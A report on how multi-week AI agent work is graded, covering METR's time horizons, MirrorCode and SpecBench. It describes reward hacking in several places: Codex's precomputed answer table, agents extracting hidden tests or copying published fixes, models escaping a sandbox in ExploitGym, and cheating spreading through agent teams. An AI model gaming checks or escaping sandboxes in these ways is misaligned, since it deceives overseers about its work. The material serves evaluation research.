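# Automatic Grading and Expert Review of Multi-Week AI Agent Tasks

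## How long agent projects are graded

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal, without a person guiding each step. Companies and outside testers now give agents projects that would take a skilled person weeks, and grade the results automatically or by expert review. Automatic grading uses a *checker*, a program that scores an agent's work, such as a suite of software tests. In *expert review*, people qualified to do the task judge whether they would accept the work. Checkers are cheap and can run as often as needed, but they measure only what their authors thought to check. Experts can assess the work as a whole, though they cost much more and often disagree with each other.

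Suppose an agent gets a computing budget and the instruction to find a cheaper way of training small language models, test it, and write up the result well enough for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the working assumption that a good human researcher might need roughly two months to produce a paper that gets in. The agent hands over a PDF, a code repository and many experiment logs. It is hard to judge how well the agent did because the project is an *open-ended task*, meaning that many quite different papers would be acceptable and part of the work is deciding what a good one would be.

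### Five kinds of grader

The simplest checker is an exact-match test, which compares the agent's output with a stored answer. This is enough for some tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-second task from the suite of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The agent must pick out the shell script from four file names, and only "run.sh" is right. On the NeurIPS project, exact matching could confirm that the PDF exists, that it keeps to the page limit and that the headline number in the paper equals the one in the logs, but a worthless paper could pass all of these checks.

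Tests that run the agent's work go further, because they grade behaviour and leave the method open. Another METR task, which takes a person about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from example files. Many different scripts would work, and a checker can try each of them on new files. Testers distinguish *visible tests*, which the agent can run while it works, from *hidden tests*, which it never sees and which decide the final score. Hidden tests matter because an agent can fit its work to the visible ones one by one. For the NeurIPS paper, a hidden test might rerun the training code on a new dataset and measure whether the claimed saving appears. This would be a strict check on the central claim, but it would not reveal that another group published the method years ago, or that the agent tuned its own method carefully and the rival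 method hardly at all.

Graders can assess such matters with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted, such as whether the paper compares its method with the strongest published one or reports how much results vary between runs. Rubrics also allow *partial credit*, a score for the share of criteria met, whereas a pass-or-fail grade would treat a near miss the same as a blank page. The cheapest grader is a *model judge*, a language model that grades work. It can read prose, which a test suite can't, and can grade a hundred papers in an afternoon. However, merits and faults outside the rubric don't affect the score, and a judge that sees only the text may accept a confident description of an experiment as proof that it was run.

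People can grade with the same rubric. A specialist will notice that the "strongest published method" in the paper is two years out of date, and may open the code when a result looks too good. This takes a specialist hours per paper, and a grader who finds a fatal flaw that no criterion mentions still has nowhere to record it.

An expert can also judge the project as a whole, without a checklist. Like a conference referee, the expert decides whether to accept the paper and may reject it for a fault that nobody foresaw. This freedom makes the verdict hard to reproduce, since two competent referees can weigh novelty against rigour differently without either making a mistake. A referee with one afternoon also will not rerun two months of experiments, and so can miss a bug that a hidden test would expose in minutes.

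### Wrong grades, and grades that only look right

A grader can accept bad work, which is a *false pass*, or reject good work, which is a *false fail*. Both could easily happen in one of METR's eight-hour tasks, where the agent has to speed up a program that simulates stock trades, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing custom code for a graphics chip while preserving everything the program does. A checker that compared outputs on a few ordinary trades would pass a fast version that mishandles rare ones, while one that required outputs to match to the last decimal place would fail a correct version because the chip rounds differently. Allowing larger differences in the outputs reduces false fails but lets in more false passes. Some false passes come from *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting the checker instead of doing what the task intends.

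A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same work the same grade each time, and *valid* if its grades reflect what the person who set the task wanted. Test suites are usually almost perfectly reliable, and people tend to trust them for that reason, but a suite that tests the wrong thing will give the same wrong grade on every run. Experts judge directly whether the work is what was wanted, but their grades vary around the correct one. Averaging the grades of ten experts removes much of this variation, while running a flawed test suite ten times doesn't correct its error.

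Reliability is also much easier to measure than validity, since one only has to grade the same work twice. Measuring validity requires a better grader to compare with, which for long projects is usually expert review, even though experts sometimes disagree. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' results drop substantially when their work is scored holistically instead of algorithmically. This could mean that the algorithms pass too much, or that the holistic graders want things that nobody asked the agent for. David Rein, a METR researcher, leaned towards the first explanation in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, where he said that algorithmic scoring might lead METR to overestimate what models can do.

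### Why length makes grading harder

Longer projects have more acceptable end states. The three-second question has one right answer. Many different scripts could correctly complete the data-conversion task, but they must all behave the same way, so a checker can still test for that behaviour. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers that have little in common, so no stored answer or fixed set of tests could cover them.

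More of the requirements also go unwritten. METR makes its tasks self-contained and gives people and agents the same instructions, whereas professionals ordinarily rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, which gives a rough measure of how much familiarity helps. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The same study rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though they were improving at a similar pace on both. Messy tasks are also the hardest to write a complete checker for, so a suite that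 needs automatic scoring will tend to leave them out.

A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the checker. If the chance were one in a thousand at each step, an agent would find the flaw about 10% of the time in a 100-step run and about 95% of the time in a 3,000-step run. Real agents don't search at random, so these figures only illustrate how fast the risk grows with the length of the run.

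Long tasks are also scarce, because human attempts at them take so much time. For its original study METR gathered more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so the same number of hours would cover only 15 attempts at month-long projects. Running the agent repeatedly on the same tasks is easier but adds limited precision, because a given agent always passes or always fails many of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Precision therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks, and when few of them are long, an error in one grader can change the result substantially. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested the effect of leaving out the publicly available tasks.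 The measured time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a handful of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. METR thought the scores on those tasks were legitimate, but one or two faulty graders among them would have distorted the estimate considerably.

### The time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. It is calculated from pass-or-fail grades on many tasks. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

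To get human times for the calculation, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is nearly four. If nobody has tried a task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates the time. These figures are rough. By METR's own analysis in March 2026, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR leaves out failed attempts, although they are also a sign of difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included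 them and found horizons 28–47% longer.

Next, the agent attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's later practice), and each run is graded pass or fail. Some tasks produce a score on a scale, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also searches the runs for reward hacking, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and can change the grade, so this largely automatic measure includes some human judgment, directed at false passes.

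METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If *t* is the human time for a task, the estimated chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit estimates two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*. The chance of success is one half at *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 should pass 50% of the time at two hours, 33% at four hours and 20% at eight. It should pass 80% of the time at 30 minutes, which is its 80% time horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The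 fit gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. METR calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve.

The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so a grading error can move a horizon in an unexpected direction. As an experiment, METR changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found difficulty almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement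 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025, the strongest agents were passing most of METR's tasks, and the suite had too few long ones. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

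METR updated 53 of its original 170 tasks. It rewrote the definitions of 27, corrected the human time for 13 and did both for another 13. METR said the tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack or had errors in the scoring function. It removed or redefined 55 tasks, about a third of the original set, not counting those where only the human time changed. It gave no breakdown by cause, so the share with broken checkers is unknown. Still, these were fairly short tasks that specialists had built for automatic scoring, and faults of this kind turned up after nearly a year of public use. Checkers for month-long projects are unlikely to do better at the first attempt.

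The time horizons also changed. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and its figures do not separate the effect of fixing faulty tasks from that of adding new ones. The margins of error narrowed but stayed wide, running from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In November it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

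These grades may eventually help decide when AI development should halt. OpenAI's safety framework says the company will halt further development if its models speed up AI research past a certain point without adequate safeguards, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody can measure that point. It proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is about 330 working hours, some 20 times the length at which METR called the January suite unreliable. Grading errors would change when the halt came. At the post's assumed rate of one doubling every three and a half months, a horizon wrong by a factor of two would move the halt by three and a half months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would rather limit the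 amount of computation used in training, arguing that evaluations miss unknown dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Neither measure requires grading projects. But loss leaves out the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use capability evaluations to adjust the computing limit as training becomes more efficient.

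## MirrorCode: rebuilt programs scored by hidden tests

An automatic checker for weeks of work is easier to write if the agent has to rebuild an existing program, because the correct output for any input is whatever the original program prints. The research group Epoch AI built *MirrorCode* with METR to test agents this way on 25 programs, the hardest of which might take an engineer months to rebuild without AI. In April, Rein (2026) announced preliminary *MirrorCode* results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks, and Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June. *MirrorCode* is probably the strongest attempt so far to grade work of this length using only a program.

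### How a run works

All 25 programs have a command-line interface, where the user types a command and the program prints text in reply. They include small Unix utilities, bioinformatics and cryptography tools, compression programs, and interpreters, which run code written in a particular language. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program, which it can run without being able to read the source code.

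The agent learns what to build mainly by running the original program. Suppose a program that edits evolutionary trees has a command that removes short branches, but the manual doesn't cover branches exactly at the cut-off length. The agent can make a small tree with such a branch, run the original on it and reproduce that behavior. On an ordinary project, an engineer would have to ask someone or guess.

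Agents write their versions in one of six programming languages, without outside code libraries. Epoch AI argues that an agent without the source code can't translate the program piece by piece and has to devise an overall structure. The agent can score its code against the visible tests as often as it likes while it works.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI drew some from the original program's test suite and some from real-world data, and produced others with the help of language models. On average, it hides 34% of the tests from the agent. For each test, the checker runs the agent's program and compares its output, including error messages, with the original's. The two must match exactly, so printing "3.5" where the original prints "3.50" fails the test. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

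MirrorCode also uses an exact-match checker, the simplest kind, but runs it thousands of times on the behaviour of a whole program. A false pass would require a rebuilt program whose errors were all in behaviour that no test covers. False fails can happen more easily. If the original has a bug that shows up in a test, the agent has to reproduce it, and an agent that fixed the bug would fail the whole task.

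Epoch AI also designed the scoring to block three obvious ways of cheating. An agent could write a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program, so scoring takes place in a separate sandbox where the original is absent. It could store the answers to the visible tests in a table, but that table would fail on the hidden tests. It could also try to tamper with the scoring code, but it can't reach that code from the sandbox where it works. Epoch AI then told agents to cheat for a high score, and none succeeded against the current set-up.

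That is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, though it covers only the agents that Epoch AI tried. The tests also stay hidden only if agents can't escape the sandbox. Clark's *Import AI 466* describes a separate test, ExploitGym, in which two OpenAI models with reduced safeguards against hacking escaped onto the internet. They inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold the solutions and took them from its production database. Nobody has reported anything similar on MirrorCode, but its tests have to stay secret from agents that may run for days.

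### One failed test out of 2,001

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times faster. The range is wide because Epoch AI estimated the human time rather than timing engineers on the task.

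Opus 4.7 did not solve gotree under the benchmark's own rule, although Epoch AI writes that it "solved" the task. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for handling date annotations. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a note and calls the result near-perfect. Most people who wanted a working gotree would presumably accept it, so for their purposes the official grade is a false fail.

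An all-or-nothing rule is more severe than it sounds. If a program passes each test with probability *p*, and the *n* tests are independent of one another, it passes all of them with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 2,001, this comes to about 13.5%. A version of gotree that gets 999 cases in a thousand right would fail the task about six times out of seven. To have an even chance, it would need to be right about 99.965% of the time. The rule also bears harder on programs with more tests:

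| Number of tests | 99% right on each | 99.9% right on each | 99.99% right on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.9% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 2,001 | below 0.001% | 13.5% | 82% |

The number of tests depends partly on how many the original developers wrote and how many Epoch AI added. Two rebuilt programs of equal quality can therefore have very different chances of passing.

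Real tests are not independent, however, because many of them run the same code, and this changes the odds a good deal. If the part of gotree that reads tree files mishandles quotation marks, every test whose input contains one will fail, and a single correction will fix them all. At 99.9%, a rebuilt gotree fails two tests on average. If failures came in batches of 20, the average could stay the same while about 90% of versions passed every test.

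The agent can also run the visible tests and fix whatever fails. If it passes all of those, only the hidden tests can make it fail. Gotree would have about 680 hidden tests if its share of them is average, and 99.9% accuracy on each would give the agent about an even chance of passing them all. This assumes that the code does as well on hidden tests as on visible ones. Agents' code often does worse on hidden tests, and SpecBench was built to measure that gap.

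Separate attempts aren't independent either. Epoch AI's note suggests that the best versions of gotree all failed the same test. If so, the cause was probably something specific to that test, and running the agent ten more times might well produce ten more scores of 2,000. It would be worth checking whether an agent could reasonably have discovered the behaviour being tested. Epoch AI says its tasks contain enough information to be fair, and the agent could have tried the command on the original program. But with more than 40 commands to explore, it would have needed a reason to try that particular input.

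According to the paper's results as Clark quotes them, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that scored above 99%. Lowering the threshold from a perfect score to 99% would therefore raise the count from 17 to 21. Whether 99% is good enough depends on the program. A fault in gotree's date annotations is unlikely to harm anyone, but one of the targets, mailauth, checks whether an email really comes from its stated sender. A version that was wrong about one message in a hundred could be useless, particularly if an attacker could choose the message.

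Partial credit would instead make average test scores cluster near the top and unfinished programs look almost done. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that models typically pass 90% or more of the tests even when they fail a task. On ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, Vals AI found that the top models each pass at least half the hidden tests on most tasks, and that differences between them appear at a threshold of 95%. A strict threshold separates strong agents better. Also reporting the results at 99% would show how many failures were near misses.

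### Scores and budgets

At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. The figure of 17 out of 25 programs (68%) is higher than Opus 4.7's 56% because it counts every program on which any model had at least one perfect run.

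With only 25 programs, a score of 56% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points if each program were scored pass or fail. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests because the models attempted the same programs, but Opus 4.7's 12-point lead over GPT-5.5 still depends on a few programs.

The hardest target was ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and formats it. Models also struggled with mailauth and with part of a mathematics package. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the benchmark's "Large" group, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be true if Epoch AI sorted the programs by something other than length. Length is a poor guide to the work involved. Clark gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, a command that picks out and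 reorders the columns of a table, presumably because the count covers the much bigger package it belongs to.

Many software benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent between $1 and $10, even on work that would take a person weeks, so a failure may only mean that the money ran out. On one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, a single run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Newer models can cost more or less than older ones. GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1.

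For the study, Epoch AI set no time limit and allowed a billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, with more for the large programs. Its public leaderboard drops the small programs, which every tested model rebuilt reliably, and keeps 15 medium and large ones. The agent rebuilds each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each model attempts the resulting 30 tasks three times, with 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The score is the average share of perfect results. At the price of the gotree run, the 90 attempts would cost about $22,600 per model. The seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run before it was half finished.

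Epoch AI warns against comparing leaderboard scores directly with those in the study. Removing the easy programs should lower a model's score, while the extra tokens could raise it. The launch scores are also becoming outdated. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on Epoch AI's combined index of software engineering benchmarks. Neither model was among the three leaders at launch, so 56% probably understates what the best agents can now do on the original 25 programs.

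### What the original program settles in advance

MirrorCode can grade weeks of work automatically because the developers of the original programs did part of the work years ago. The developers of gotree, for example, had to find out what biologists do with evolutionary trees, decide which commands would help them, and choose how each command should handle missing or contradictory data. An agent that rebuilds gotree inherits these decisions. It can write the program in many ways but must reproduce gotree's behaviour, so the task is not open-ended in the way that the NeurIPS project is.

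The requirements also stay fixed. In a real 17-week project, users would probably see an early version in the third or fourth week and ask for something different, so it would help to have written code that was easy to change. MirrorCode's scoring doesn't reward this. There are also no colleagues to coordinate with and no later developer who has to understand the result. Messy, duplicated code that prints the right text gets the same score as a clear, well-organised program. METR has studied code quality separately by asking maintainers to review code that had passed its tests.

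A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the launch, went further and argued that the programs are mostly collections of standard, separate functions with little architecture. If that is right, a MirrorCode task is long because it has many parts, each of which an agent could already manage. Gotree partly supports this objection. Epoch AI's estimate of 80 to 680 hours for its 40 commands works out to 2 to 17 hours per command. METR had already measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series. Opus 4.7 may therefore have done 40 jobs of a familiar size, with tests to catch its mistakes after each one.

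The division overstates how separate the commands are. They share code for reading and storing trees, so a bad early choice there would cause problems in all of them. Keeping 40 jobs consistent over 14 hours is also an achievement. The objection is weaker for interpreters and for pkl, because the features of a language interact and can't be built in isolation. Still, two tasks that would each take a person 17 weeks can differ greatly in how much has to be kept consistent at once, and neither the human time nor the number of tests passed measures that.

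METR had hoped MirrorCode would help fill the gap in its supply of long tasks. Its staff have since said that the tasks turned out less representative of its existing suite, and that models seem to have partly saturated them while the benchmark was still in development. If METR simply added MirrorCode to its time-horizon suite, most of the longest tasks would be rebuilding jobs with a perfect answer key. An agent that was especially good at such jobs would get a long horizon, but it would be hard to tell how well it could do other work of the same length.

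*SWE-Recreation* (Ding and Xiao, 2026) extends the method from programs that print text to graphical applications. The agent gets a running application that it can use only as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Two versions of such an application can differ in thousands of pixels and still do the same job, so exact matching would reject nearly every rebuild. Ding and Xiao instead grade against a hidden, human-written checklist of complete tasks that a user should be able to carry out. This brings back some human judgment, since people have to decide which tasks matter.

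### Whether the models had seen the code before

The target programs are open source, so models were probably trained on the original code, and cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem. A model could reproduce much of gotree from memory, for example, and its score would then be weak evidence that it could rebuild an unfamiliar program.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation contributed, and it expects the measured abilities to carry over to code a model has never seen.

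Successes on programs that passed the memorisation screen are the stronger evidence, because they suggest that an agent can do the work without reciting the source code. Failures on the other programs show that memory was not sufficient, but they are weaker evidence because those programs may also have been harder, and memory may have helped with the parts that the agent got right. Comparing solve rates for memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty would be more informative, although few of the 25 programs could be matched this way.

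A model can also benefit from having seen code that it couldn't reproduce. A model that has read gotree's source, or discussions of its bugs, may have a sense of which odd cases the developers handled. This matters because under an all-or-nothing rule, a program that fails a test on even one such case gets no credit. The model may also have seen some of the hidden tests, since Epoch AI took some of them from the programs' own test suites, which are usually public for open-source projects.

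Some features of the design make memory less useful. An agent that has to write in Ada can't simply copy Go code it remembers. Both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in several languages, for between $100 and $400. But current models translate between languages well, so changing the language only prevents them from copying remembered code directly.

Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 programs as ready-made tasks and kept the other three private to guard against developers training their models on the published tasks, on purpose or by accident. A model that did much better on the 22 than on the three would be suspect, although three programs are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Keeping tasks private also can't undo earlier exposure, because the programs' source code may have been online for years. The most direct check would be to have agents rebuild software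 whose code has never been public, such as a company's internal tools, where exact matching would work just as well.

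## SpecBench and agent teams: how agents exploit weak checkers in long runs

An agent that reruns its visible tests after every change can end up with code that passes those tests but fails at much else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this problem by having agents build 30 programs from written specifications. Its reference versions of these programs range from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000.

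MirrorCode simply holds back about a third of its tests, but SpecBench uses two different kinds. Its visible tests check one feature at a time. Its hidden tests combine the same features, as people do when they use a program. The average program has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and the benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

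Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. They argue that the specification already requires every combination in the hidden tests, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests try each SQL command by itself, and agents often wrote separate code for each. A hidden test might use JOIN to merge a table of employees with a table of departments, GROUP BY to group the resulting rows by a column from the departments table, and HAVING to filter the groups. The grouping code fails on this query because it has no information about the columns the join added. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

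### Program size, extra steps and extra tests

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent they paired with several other models. In most settings the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps.

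Larger programs also had larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The main text gives 27 and specifies that this applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size predicts even the 90th percentile only loosely, with an R² of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues report a worst-case gap of 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

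Part of this trend may come from sparser testing rather than program length. The short programs average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about one test per 100 lines. The long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or about one per 840 lines. A team that kept writing tests as its program grew might see a smaller gap.

Extra tests did not help reliably, though. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the SQL gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so this improvement is about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

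Extra steps did not close the typical gap either, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up routines for graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each routine ran alone, while the hidden measure was whether a whole AI model trained faster with it. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points above the rate on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points above it after 100.

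### How much of the gap is cheating

A program can have a large gap without any cheating. Suppose an agent writes a program that handles each feature correctly in 95% of cases, so it passes about 95% of the tests that use one feature. If a hidden test uses four features and the errors are independent, the program passes it 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, which gives a gap of 14 points. The study of graphics chips has a similar weakness, because it counted a run as reward hacking whenever the routine got faster and the whole model did not. If a routine takes up 1% of training time, an agent can double its speed without cheating and make almost no difference to the total.

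Zhao and colleagues supply a good counterexample themselves. They ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision to pass a different, widely used set of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had fitted it to the visible tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided work. It looks more like unfinished work, since the tests that guided the developers contained no invalid programs.

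To separate the causes, Zhao and colleagues read representative programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. The most common failure was features that did not work together. Deliberate exploits were rare, and according to the paper, the SQL failure was not one.

The clearest deliberate exploit came from Codex on the compiler task. It precomputed the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program managing the run ranked candidates by visible score alone, so it chose the table, though a developer who looked at both for five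 minutes would have kept the real compiler.

The gap is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but a poor measure of how often agents cheat, because it can have other causes. It should also be read alongside the hidden score, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

### Kinds of exploit

Codex's table is an extreme case of *special-casing*, in which an agent writes code for the specific tests it knows about. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found milder cases on scientific tasks, where, to pass the tests, agents wrote in plausible results instead of computing them. Hidden tests usually catch special-casing.

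An agent can also alter the scorer, for instance by interfering with the software that reports whether a test passed. Hidden tests don't protect against this if the same compromised software runs them. Testers can prevent much of this tampering by scoring the finished work in a separate environment, as MirrorCode does.

Agents sometimes find published answers too. Kapoor and colleagues counted eight cases on a web-research benchmark in which agents found the answers online. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, found the later fix in the code's version history. Because a copied answer is correct, it also passes the hidden tests.

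Agents can target the hidden tests themselves. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about one task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

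Long runs give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the checker, and they increase the risk in other ways too. Once an exploit has raised the score, a search that keeps the best-scoring version so far will build on it. The code also grows until nobody reads all of it, which leaves the tests as the only check. Finally, an agent fails many times in a long run, and it may be more willing to cheat after those failures.

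Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this last effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until the models cheated on programming problems, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples of a teammate's work. GPT-5.5 copied the more contagious of two exploits in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. It cheated on roughly 15% to 25% of the tasks where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after reading the error messages. Those tasks were presumably harder than average, which may account for part of the increase.

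### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly assign long projects to teams of agents that read and build on each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. Its 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents worked on short programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated, so this design avoids the ambiguity in SpecBench's gap.

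When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiment, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The low rate for agents working alone depended on how Vaid worded the instructions. When single agents were also told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no teammate's example to copy. Among agents with an empty record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Many real software projects have this rule, so the higher rate may be the more realistic baseline.

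Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied a good deal among the other models. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it held one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found a different pattern with older models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the more contagious exploit in 52% to 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, so a team can't assume that one developer's models are immune.

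Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

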